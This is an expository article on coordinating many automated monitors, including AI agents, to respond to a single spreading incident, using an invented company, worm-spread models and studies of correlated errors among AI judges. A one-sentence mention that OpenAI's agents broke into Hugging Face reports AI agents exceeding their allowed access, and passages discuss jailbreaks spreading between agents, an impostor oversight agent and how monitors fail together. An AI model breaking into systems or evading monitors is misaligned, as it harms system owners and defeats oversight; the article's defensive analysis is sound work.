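# Coordinating many automated monitors to respond to one detected incident

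## What the task is and the words it needs

Coordinated incident response by automated monitors means getting many systems to respond together to one failure, intrusion or misbehaving AI agent after a single system has detected it. Engineers have mostly studied the parts of this task separately. Research on sensor networks covers how multiple detectors reach one decision, robotics research covers how to divide jobs among a team, and computer security research covers what an organisation should do once it knows something is wrong. These parts have to be combined because the system that raises the alarm often has only some of the evidence and often cannot stop the problem itself.

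In this example, which uses an invented company and invented figures, the company has 1,000 monitors, 100 at each of ten sites. A *monitor* is an automated system that watches other systems and raises alerts. Each of these watches twenty machines, so the company has 20,000 machines. At two in the morning, a monitor at the fifth site reports a problem with a clean-up process that should delete old temporary files on one machine. The process has copied itself to a second machine and then a third, and is deleting files that other programs need. The monitor can read the activity on its own machines, but it has no access to the scheduler at the second site that launched the process, or to the account service at the first site that issues the credentials the process uses to log on to its next machine.

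### From detection to standing down

An *alert* is one monitor's report that something may be wrong, such as the report from the fifth site. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes an event (any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login) from an adverse event, which has some negative consequence. It notes that it often takes more analysis to tell whether adverse events amount to an incident. For coordination, an *incident* is the single underlying failure or attack to which one or more alerts refer. If forty monitors report the clean-up process, the company has forty alerts and one incident. The institute's definition of an incident comes from a federal statute and depends on whether harm was done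 "without lawful authority" or security policy was breached. A clean-up job that nobody tampered with fits that wording awkwardly, though the damage is the same, so the wider sense is more useful.

The monitors next have to confirm the detection, because the process might be a planned job or the first monitor might be misreading a log. Monitors on neighbouring machines can look for the same file, and the scheduler's log can show whether anyone ordered the job. At some point the company has to declare an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends doing so if the problem needs a second team, customers can see it, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. An hour suits engineers with pagers, but if the number of affected machines in the invented company doubled every five minutes, it would grow from three to about 12,000 in that time.

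Then the alert has to reach the systems that hold the missing evidence or can act on the incident: the scheduler, the account service, and the monitors at the nine other sites, which can search for copies of the process. Their findings go into an *incident record*, the shared account of the incident's evidence, status, owner and actions taken. Nelson and colleagues also recommend listing the next steps and the expected time frame for each assigned action. Google advises letting several people edit the record at once and accepts that it may be messy, but warns against keeping it on the software being repaired.

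Deciding means choosing among actions that all do some harm. Suspending the process's account would also stop the legitimate jobs that run under it. Cutting the fifth site off from the other nine would stop the spread between sites but leave 2,000 machines exposed. A *coordinator* is the system or person that holds the incident record and assigns the work. Once the choice is made, the coordinator gives each action to a *responder*, a system or person that acts on the incident. One system may be both monitor and responder. Google's nearest equivalent to a coordinator is a human incident commander, who keeps every role not delegated to someone else. That default is worth copying because it leaves no task without an owner.

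*Containment* means stopping the failure from spreading, before anyone repairs its cause. In the invented case, the account service suspends the account, so the process can no longer log on to new machines. The deleted files are still missing, the fault is still in the script, and copies may still be running on machines they have already reached. Nelson and colleagues separate containment from eradication, which removes whatever the incident left behind, and from recovery, which they say now often takes weeks or months. A response with minutes to act can use them only for containment.

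The last step is standing down, when responders return to their ordinary work and temporary blocks are removed. This step needs a written condition. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document*, a sample record for an overloaded Shakespeare search service, lists exit criteria beside the current commander's name, and the first is adding a newly discovered sonnet to the search index. For the clean-up process, the condition might be that no monitor at any site has found a running copy for an hour and that the scheduler no longer holds the faulty script. Responders may also have to repeat earlier steps. If a monitor at the eighth site finds a copy running under a different account, the company has to return to confirmation while the incident is still under way.

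### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

"Many systems, one incident" can describe quite different engineering problems, and a method built for one may do badly at another.

Combining several monitors' reports of one event into a single judgement is called *fusion*. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic model. K sensors observe the same phenomenon, and each chooses between two hypotheses, H₀ (the phenomenon is absent) and H₁ (it is present). Each sensor sends its choice, coded as −1 or +1, to a fusion centre, which makes the global decision. Sending the choice instead of the raw observations saves power and bandwidth. To decide that the phenomenon is present, the centre might require a single +1 (an OR rule), a +1 from all K sensors (an AND rule), or some number in between (a k-out-of-n rule). *Optimal Inference for Distributed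 Detection* (2016), a thesis, lists tolerance of failed sensors among the benefits of spreading detection across sensors, and slower processing as the main drawback.

The model fits the invented case imperfectly because it assumes that all the sensors observe the same thing. With three affected machines, at most three of the site's 100 monitors have anything to report, while a majority rule would wait for 51. The other 97 are right about their own machines, but their reports don't help determine whether the site has an incident. A failure that spreads from machine to machine violates the model's assumption until it has reached nearly all of them.

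Coordinating many responders to one event is an allocation problem, so the output is a set of assignments rather than a verdict. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) draws on a taxonomy by Gerkey and Matarić that classifies problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the assignment is immediate or extends over time. In the paper's small example, robot 1 can push and has 4 units of effort, while robot 2 can push and pull and has 6. Task 1 needs 3 units of pushing and 3 of pulling, task 2 needs 3 of pushing, and task 3 needs 1 of pulling. Robot 2 could finish task 1 alone, but it would then have no effort left for task 3, which robot 1 cannot do. All three tasks get done only if robot 1 contributes one unit of pushing to task 1. The most capable responder is therefore not always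 the one to send alone, since it may be the only one able to do another task.

Triage is one system handling many events. It is the daily work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts there process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. The researchers gave five common designs for an AI agent built on a large language model the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and let each search the surrounding logs before closing an alert or passing it to a human. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, about 91. One recurring fault was closing a case because a search found nothing. However, nearly all the attack alerts came from early reconnaissance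 and only two from an attacker gaining higher privileges, so the test has little bearing on a failure that is already spreading.

Confusing these jobs can duplicate work or leave an incident unhandled. A triage queue that treats each alert as a separate case could open forty investigations, each with its own record, for the forty alerts from the fifth site. If a fusion centre broadcasts that an incident is real and does nothing more, a hundred responders may try to suspend the same account, or none may try.

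### What convergence buys and what it costs

Other systems should be brought in because the evidence of an incident and the means of responding to it may be in different places. In the invented company, the sign of trouble is at the fifth site, the explanation is at the second and the most useful switch is at the first. Real organisations have the same difficulty. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any of its customers could, because it can correlate events across all of them. They also advise searching for signs of an incident on potential targets as well as known ones, since a superficial search can let the incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

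The means of action may be just as dispersed. An internet provider can block traffic that its customer cannot, and an executive may hold the only authority to shut down a critical service. Air-defence networks have a similar problem, with radars in one place and weapons in another. Coordination is harder when the systems have different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments of AI agents into those that one organisation governs, those that several govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that some failures arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The invented company is in the easiest of these settings because it has authority over all ten sites. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in a harder one in July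 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

This doesn't mean that all 1,000 monitors should converge. The easiest drawback to measure is the number of messages. If every monitor sent its findings once to every other, a single round would take 999,000 messages (1,000 × 999). If each monitor instead sent one report to a coordinator and received one reply, the round would take 2,000 messages, though all of them would pass through one point.

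Duplicated work wastes effort and can also do damage. A hundred identical searches may overload the log server just when responders need it, and uncoordinated repairs can undo each other. Google's chapter gives a fictional example in which an engineer is fighting an outage when a colleague, without her knowledge, deploys his own fix to the surviving servers, which restart and then fail. Google calls this freelancing and prevents it by allowing only the operations team to change the system during an incident. Google credits its approach to incidents with shorter recovery times but gives no figures, so the example helps explain how the harm arises more than how often it does.

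Assigning many monitors to one incident can also leave other machines unwatched. If all 100 monitors at the fifth site turned to the clean-up process, 1,997 machines with nothing wrong yet would go unmonitored, and an unrelated intrusion there could go unreported. If all 1,000 monitors did so, the company would be monitoring only the problem it already knew about, which would help an attacker who had caused that problem as a diversion. How much this matters depends on the monitors. A simple program that compares log lines with a list can probably add another search to its usual work, but an AI agent with a limited number of model calls may have to choose between the two.

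### A division of roles among AI agents

In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) describe a design that divides incident response among AI agents by role. A triage agent monitors alerts and opens an incident record, a context agent collects logs and details of the affected machines, a remediation agent proposes or carries out an approved procedure, and an oversight agent enforces approvals before any high-impact step. The agents pass tasks to each other and share evidence, recommended actions and approval decisions. In the invented company, the triage agent would open the record at two in the morning and the context agent would fetch the scheduler's log from the second site. The remediation agent would propose suspending the account but could not do so until the oversight agent had checked for permission. The paper is conceptual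 and offers the design as an illustration, without testing it. Abuadbba and colleagues also warn that an impostor posing as the oversight agent would control the last check before action, and that a mistaken summary repeated by several agents can look like agreement among them.

Other designs also divide the work among agents. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, report an argument for giving each agent a single stage of defence, because it then has fewer actions to choose among and is easier to train. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes IPCopilot, a team of four agents that breaks a large response into a tree of smaller tasks so that the agents do not lose track of the work. In this literature, "agent" can mean as little as one call to a language model. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision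 Support for Incident Response* (2025), the diagnosis, planning and risk-assessment agents are three successive calls with different instructions, and ordinary software assembles the results. Each call works from the output of the one before, so the three agents' conclusions are not independent.

Separating the roles appears to help with judging alerts. Tsegai and colleagues found that an agent reviewing its own work in the same context usually made it worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 right ones. In their alternative, one agent plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal from a separate context, and a fourth rules on the dispute. They all work through a shared ledger whose entries no agent can erase. On the same 1,247 alerts, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, about seven, and sent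 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. It raised roughly 11 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts. That is a low rate, but at 20,000 harmless alerts a day it would still give analysts more than 200 false alarms.

Cleaning up after a break-in is harder for current agents than sorting alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading language models disk images from ten compromised cloud machines, along with a security product's alerts and scans, and asked them to explain each intrusion and plan the repair. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model achieved complete detection and repair on any of the ten machines.

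## Working out how much time there is

The time available for a response depends on how fast the failure spreads. The best measurements of spread come from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network without human help. Researchers tracked the two main cases, from 2001 and 2003, closely enough to fit equations to their growth. The same equations apply to the early stages of almost anything that spreads by copying itself.

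### From the speed of spread to a deadline

Suppose each affected machine passes the failure to b others per unit of time. While most machines are still unaffected, the number affected grows exponentially, from I₀ at the start to I₀e^(bt) after time t, and doubles every (ln 2)/b. If any step of the response adds a delay d, e^(bd) times as many machines will be affected when the response takes effect.

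Exponential growth slows as more of the copies land on machines that already have one. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) models this with the logistic equation, da/dt = ba(1 − a), where a is the share of vulnerable machines already compromised. Starting from one machine among N, the failure takes about (ln N)/b to reach half of them and another 2.2/b to reach nine-tenths. A response that takes as long as (ln N)/b can therefore save at most about half of the machines. A tenfold increase in N adds only 2.3/b, so large networks don't allow much more time than small ones.

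Code Red was a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001 by trying random internet addresses. Staniford and colleagues fitted their equation to the number of scans that reached one site each hour, and found that early on an infected server compromised about 1.8 others an hour (b). With about 360,000 vulnerable servers (N), ln N is 12.8, so (ln N)/b is about 7 hours. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, use the same figures to argue that a repair scheme that hasn't reached most machines in seven hours is practically useless.

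That deadline is a rough estimate. When the same worm became active again on 1 August, the fitted rate was only 0.7 an hour. Staniford and colleagues attribute the drop to owners having repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers by then, which left fewer for the random scans to hit. Estimates of the first outbreak also differ. A rate of 1.8 an hour means doubling every 23 minutes, but *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which would extend the seven hours to more than eleven.

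Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, left far less time to respond. A single packet could infect a machine, so each copy of the worm could send packets as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

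A 60-second delay meant about 3% more infections for Code Red (e^(1.8/60) ≈ 1.03), but about 130 times as many for Slammer in its first minute (2^(60/8.5)). Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds is uncertain by one second either way, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 80 to about 250. If Slammer had kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached half of its roughly 75,000 victims in a little over two minutes, but after about three minutes its own traffic was overloading the networks it used, and growth slowed.

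Defenders responded to the Slammer worm quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites had blocked the type of traffic that carried it. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not reduce the number of infections.

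### A budget for the clean-up process

A *time budget* divides the time from the start of a failure to its containment among the steps in between. Suppose the invented company's faulty clean-up process starts on one machine and the number of affected machines doubles every five minutes. The table gives an invented time for each step. The last column shows how many machines would be affected at containment if that step alone took half as long.

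| Step | Time (s) | Elapsed (s) | Machines affected by then | At containment, if this step were halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 600 | 600 | 4 | 8 |
| Confirmation | 120 | 720 | 5 | 13 |
| Sharing | 10 | 730 | 5 | 15 |
| Decision | 300 | 1,030 | 11 | 11 |
| Assignment | 30 | 1,060 | 12 | 15 |
| Action | 120 | 1,180 | 15 | 13 |

Containment comes after 1,180 seconds, a little under twenty minutes, with about 15 machines affected. If the decision took thirty minutes instead of five, which is easily possible if someone has to wake an executive and explain the choice, the total would be about 490. If it took five seconds, the total would be about 8. (The company has 20,000 machines, so the logistic correction is small here and brings 490 down to about 480. It matters more later on. An hour's growth from three machines gives about 12,000 by the simple formula but about 7,600 by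 the logistic one.)

A second saved is worth the same at any step, so the company should look for the step where it can save the most seconds at the least cost. In this budget, that step is the decision, which takes 300 seconds, most of them probably spent waiting for a person. The company can remove that wait without improving the software by granting *standing authority*, which is permission given in advance to take a named action without asking again.

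Detection takes longer, and halving that time would save as many machines as removing the decision step. But a monitor that raises the alarm on weaker evidence will raise more false alarms, and checking them would use up some of the time saved. Speeding up sharing is hardly worth further work, because even if the alert reached every system instantly, the company would save less than half a machine. This assumes that sharing takes ten seconds. If a person has to forward the alert, sharing could take longer than the other steps combined.

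The company can also work backwards from the damage it will accept. To keep the number of affected machines below D, it must finish within (ln D)/b of the start. For fifty machines, that is about 1,690 seconds. The steps other than the decision take 880 seconds, which leaves about thirteen and a half minutes to decide. If nobody can be sure of reaching the right person in that time, someone has to grant the authority beforehand or choose an action that needs less authority.

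The weak point of this calculation is b, because the rate of spread is hard to estimate from three affected machines and a small error in it changes the result a lot. If the number doubled every three minutes instead of five, about 94 machines would be affected after the same 1,180 seconds. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a failure that happens to reach a few machines early gets ahead of the average. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a hundred outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but up to 80% in 95 of the hundred outbreaks. They advise against designing for the average, since such a system "will fail with regularity". A time budget should likewise use the fastest spread the company thinks plausible.

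Slowing the failure helps as much as responding faster. If the company always limited how quickly an account could log on to new machines, and this halved the rate of spread, about 4 machines would be affected after 1,180 seconds instead of 15. Halving the rate, b, takes the square root of the growth factor, so the benefit is greatest when the response is slow. Even if the limit applied only from the moment of detection, the total would be about 8, the same as with a five-second decision. A mild limit disrupts legitimate work less than suspending the account, so it may be reasonable to impose one before anyone confirms the alert. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal to limit each machine's connections to new destinations, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine used it. They point out that growth would still be exponential. A response would therefore still be needed,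 though the limit would allow more time for it.

### Reaction time and coverage

*Internet Quarantine* mainly examined how fast and how widespread a defence against worms would have to be, whatever technology it used. The researchers simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among all possible internet addresses, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the malicious activity, pass the information to every participant and activate the defence. They then recorded the share of machines infected after 24 hours, using the level that 95% of simulated outbreaks did not exceed. The definition leaves out confirmation and decision, so a defender who needs those steps has to fit them into the same reaction time. They take 420 seconds in the invented budget, which leaves seven minutes less for the other three steps.

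The study compared two ways of blocking the worm. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that matches a signature of the worm, wherever it comes from. To hold infections to 1% of machines, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours.

The difference arises because a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine, and each one keeps spreading the worm until its entry takes effect. At ten addresses a second, an infected machine found a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. If the defence blocked an infected machine sooner than that, the machine infected fewer than one other on average and the outbreak died out. If blocking took longer, the outbreak kept growing. A signature stops every copy of the worm at once, so the defence has to act in time only once.

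This affects which action the invented company should choose. If the number of affected machines doubles every 5 minutes, each one produces another about every 7 minutes. Isolating machines one by one would work only if the company could find and isolate each within about 7 minutes of its becoming affected, which is much less than the total time available of nearly 20 minutes. Suspending the account that all the copies use works like a signature. A slower action that stops every copy can therefore be better than a fast one that has to be repeated for each machine.

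Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 addresses a second, ten times the rate in the main simulation, blacklisting had to act within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to act within about 2 minutes. These figures assume that every machine on the internet took part in the defence and was notified of the infection at the same moment.

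Moore and colleagues then dropped that assumption. They placed 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected on a map of 6,378 networks, and let only some networks filter the traffic. When the customers of three-quarters of all networks filtered at their own borders, with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything passing through them, it reached fewer than 5%. Filtering by these few providers was more effective because most traffic between networks had to cross their equipment.

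A faster response could not make up for gaps in coverage. With the 100 best-connected providers filtering, only 0.3% of the paths between networks stayed open, but a worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% of the machines, even if the defence reacted in less than a second.

A company with a thousand monitors may gain more from finding the systems that every copy of a failure must pass through than from adding monitors. In the invented case, the account service is one of these systems. But if some machines accepted old credentials without checking them, and a tenth of the process's log-ons still succeeded after the suspension, the number of affected machines would go on doubling every 50 minutes. It would grow from 15 to about 2,000 in six hours, and the incident record might show the incident as contained throughout.

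### Distributing the fix as fast as the failure

Blocking a worm does not repair the vulnerable machines. Each one needs a patch, a small piece of software that removes the worm and closes the hole it used. Shakkottai and Srikant compared two ways of delivering a patch. One is to have machines download it from a fixed group of servers. The other is a peer-to-peer network, in which each patched machine also supplies the patch to others, so the number of suppliers grows exponentially, as the number of infected machines does.

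The second model has three groups: susceptible machines S, infected machines I and patched machines P. It measures time in units of 1/b, about 33 minutes for Code Red. The key quantity is γ, the ratio of the fastest rate at which a patched machine can pass on the patch to the rate at which an infected machine can pass on the worm. The equations are:

dP/dt = γ(S + I)P/N

dI/dt = SI/N − γIP/N

In the second equation, the first term counts new infections and the second counts infected machines that receive the patch. If γ is greater than 1, the largest number of machines infected at once grows only in proportion to N^(1/γ). If γ is 1 or less, it grows in proportion to N.

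Shakkottai and Srikant simulated a worm like Code Red, starting with 25 infected machines and 10 patched ones. With γ equal to 1, infections peaked at about 110,000 and the outbreak lasted about 14 hours. With γ equal to 2, they peaked at about 1,800 and the outbreak lasted just over 5 hours. With the fixed servers, they peaked at about 230,000 and the outbreak lasted 25 hours. The model may still overstate how well the servers would do, because it assumes 7,800 patches every 33 minutes, while the paper also reports that owners patched only about 15,000 machines in eight hours during the real outbreak.

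*On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) reports a related result for a different design, in which dedicated servers pass alerts among themselves and then filter traffic and distribute patches to nearby machines. In this design, the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate. Both papers suggest that a modest advantage in speed can prevent many infections, and that slowing the worm is as good a way to gain that advantage as speeding up the patch.

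Neither result covers the time needed to prepare the fix. In Shakkottai and Srikant's formula, the peak is proportional to the number of machines infected when distribution begins. If a patch for Code Red came an hour later, that number would be about six times as large (e^1.8), and with γ equal to 2 the peak would rise from 1,800 to about 11,000. *Internet Quarantine* observes that designing and testing a patch usually takes days, and during Code Red it took sixteen days to remove the vulnerability from most machines. The peer-to-peer results come from simulation, since nobody had built such a system to measure.

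Sharing an alert among monitors is easier than sharing a patch among machines because an alert is small. Gossip, in which each informed system passes a message to randomly chosen others, can spread the alert with the same exponential growth. In the invented budget, sharing takes 10 seconds while the failure doubles every 300 seconds, so the alert spreads faster than the failure. But the alert can't help contain the failure until the systems that receive it have an action they are permitted to take.

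In Shakkottai and Srikant's design, machines ask for the patch and check it before installing it. A program that installs a fix on any machine it can reach is much harder to justify, because the owner hasn't agreed to it and any error would spread as fast as the fix. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier called a proposal to spread software updates like worms "a stupid idea" and complained that the idea comes back every few years.

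AI agents add another difficulty because the deadline can be a number of rounds of conversation, which agents may get through in seconds or in days. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI agent ignore its restrictions, spreading between agents that talk in pairs. In each round, an infected agent may infect its partner, and infected agents sometimes recover by themselves. Each agent has one partner per round, so the number infected can at most double, and a jailbreak that starts in one agent needs at least ten rounds to reach a thousand.

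Earlier defences against this kind of jailbreak introduce a shared "cure", which also passes from agent to agent. According to the paper's analysis, agents then keep retrieving the cure itself, and their behaviour loses its earlier variety. Unlike a patched web server, an agent that received the cure may no longer do its original work properly. The fraction of agents free of the jailbreak would therefore overstate how much of the system had recovered.

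### Where the comparison with worms fails

Some failures grow linearly rather than exponentially. The first version of Code Red hardly spread, because a programming error gave its random number generator the same starting value on every machine. All copies tried the same sequences of addresses, so extra copies found few new victims. With linear growth, a delay adds to the damage instead of multiplying it. If the invented company's scheduler put the faulty script on one new machine every minute, and the script never copied itself, about 20 machines would be affected after 1,180 seconds. Taking thirty minutes to decide would raise that to about 45, compared with 490 in the exponential case, so there would be time to ask someone.

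Other failures spread so fast that no time budget can limit how many machines they reach. If an administrator sends a faulty setting to all 20,000 machines at once, every machine has it before any monitor raises an alert. Responding quickly still matters, but only because the damage on each machine may get worse with time. An incident may also have a fixed deadline. The Code Red worm was programmed to switch from spreading to attacking at midnight, and CAIDA, an internet measurement group, recorded that most of the infected machines stopped scanning in the hour before. Anyone who knew about the switch had a deadline that did not depend on b.

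Slow intrusions leave more time for a decision. Staniford and colleagues describe a "contagion" worm that never scans for victims. It waits for ordinary connections between machines and copies itself along them, so there is almost no unusual traffic to detect. To show how far such a worm could spread, they examined a file-sharing program at one large university and found that 5,800 university machines had exchanged data with about 9 million distinct addresses in a month. If the number of machines affected by such an intrusion doubled once a day, a thirty-minute decision would add about 1.5% to the damage. Detection could take weeks, so the company would do better to work on finding the intrusion and establishing its full extent than on cutting minutes from the decision. Acting within seconds on the first alert might even do harm if it showed the intruder which compromised machines the company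 had found.

An attacker can also change the quantities in the formula. Staniford and colleagues note that a worm spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines, and an attacker with a prepared list of vulnerable targets can skip most of that stage. For a worm that spreads as fast as Code Red, starting with 10,000 infected machines instead of one would remove about 5 of the 7 hours. In their simulation, a worm that combined such a list with faster and better-organised scanning infected almost every vulnerable machine in roughly 15 minutes. They estimated that with a list of nearly all vulnerable servers, the whole process could take less than thirty seconds. Although that last figure was calculated rather than observed, it means that a past incident is a poor guide to the shortest deadline an attacker can impose.

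Attackers can also adapt to the defence. If each copy of a worm changes its own content, no single signature matches them all, and in the extreme case content filtering does no better than blacklisting. For the simulated Code Red, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. Attackers can also target the response. In 2002 experts mostly identified new worms by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which took hours, and Staniford and colleagues warned that an attacker might flood those lists while releasing the worm.

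An attacker may also choose to stop the spread. A version of Slammer that stopped scanning once it had infected every vulnerable machine could have stayed hidden on more than 75,000 of them, and Moore and colleagues thought investigators might never have identified many of these. An hour without a running copy is reasonable evidence that an accident like the clean-up process has stopped spreading, but an attacker who knew the company's rule for standing down could wait an hour and a half before resuming.

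## Deciding whether the alerts are real and belong to one incident

The invented time budget allows 120 seconds for confirmation. In that time the company has to find out whether the first alert is real and whether the other alerts arriving belong to the same incident. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes how AI agents investigated an alert about a suspicious sequence of commands. The alert was a false alarm because the commands belonged to a legitimate monitoring job, but the agents noticed that an earlier process in the same chain had exposed a credential, which no alert had reported.

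### Combining several verdicts

Most of the company's monitors have no access to the three affected machines, so suppose the company sends the first monitor's logs to ten others and has each one check them for a runaway process. Each monitor detects 60% of real incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless logs, and we assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the company acts when any one of the ten monitors raises an alert, it will catch 99.99% of real incidents but also act on 9.6% of harmless logs (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If it waits for three alerts, it will still catch 98.8% of incidents and act on only about 0.011% of harmless logs. This works because three monitors rarely flag the same harmless log by chance, while six of the ten will detect a typical real incident.

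Counting votes treats all monitors alike. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best rule for monitors of different quality. Let P_D be the chance that a monitor detects a real incident and P_F the chance that it raises a false alarm. The fusion centre adds ln(P_D/P_F) for each monitor that raises an alert and ln((1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F)) for each one that does not. It compares the total with a threshold that depends on how common incidents are and how harmful each kind of error is.

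For the company's monitors, an alert adds 4.1 and a negative verdict subtracts only 0.9, because each monitor misses 40% of real incidents. Three alerts and seven negatives come to 5.9, so this result is about 380 times as likely if the incident is real than if it is not. That may still not be enough, because if only one in a thousand of the logs the company checks shows a real incident, the chance that this one does is about 28%. If four of the ten monitors had alerted instead of three, the chance would be 98%.

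The weights matter more when the monitors differ. An alert from a monitor with 60% detection and 0.1% false alarms adds 6.4. An alert from a monitor with 90% detection and 10% false alarms adds 2.2, so two alerts of the second kind count for less than one of the first.

To set the weights, the company has to know each monitor's error rates, but *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are often unavailable. It proposes estimating them by comparing each monitor with the combined verdict of all the others. This doesn't require known answers, but if most of the monitors make the same mistake, one that gets it right will lose weight. *Distributed decision fusion using empirical estimation* takes the safer approach of learning the rule from past examples with known answers, but this requires a large sample, and a company may have had few confirmed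 incidents.

### When the monitors err together

A *common-mode error* is a mistake that many monitors make together because they share a model, data source or design. Suppose an update changes the log format, so that there is a 0.5% chance that all ten monitors misread a harmless log at once. Under the three-of-ten rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.011% to about 0.51%, or about 45 times as high. If one log in a thousand shows a real incident, the chance that an alarm is genuine falls from 90% to 16%. Testing the monitors one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each one's false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

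Requiring more votes doesn't help. Even if the company waited for all ten monitors to alert, it would still act on 0.5% of harmless logs, and it would catch only 0.6% of real incidents (0.6¹⁰). Ten alerts are therefore almost as likely on a harmless log, through a shared mistake, as in a real incident, so they are very weak evidence. Four alerts and six negatives are much stronger evidence, because that result is more than 50,000 times as likely in a real incident as on a harmless log. The independent weights would wrongly rank the ten alerts higher.

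Chair and Varshney's rule assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated errors, using a correlation coefficient for every pair, trio and larger group of monitors. Ten monitors have 1,013 such groups, and the company would need one set of coefficients for real incidents and another for harmless logs. It probably couldn't get enough data to estimate them.

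Ten copies of one AI model come close to the worst case, since asking them is much like asking one model ten times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which a model was asked each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

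Using different models helps, though less than the number of models suggests. If the errors of n monitors have an average correlation ρ, the monitors are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. At the same correlation, all 100 monitors at the company's fifth site would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

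Better models don't seem to have more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found on a larger scale that the more accurate two models were, the more often they picked the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

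Accepting only confident verdicts may not remove the shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated 96% of another grading model's most confident mistakes, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

None of these studies tested monitors watching live machines, so their exact figures may not apply here. But they suggest that the invented 0.5% is not too pessimistic, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between the monitors' false alarms, which is within the range measured by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues.

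Voting can still help when failures are not independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected from independent failures. Letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though independent failures would have left fewer than one. In other tests the benefit disappeared. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

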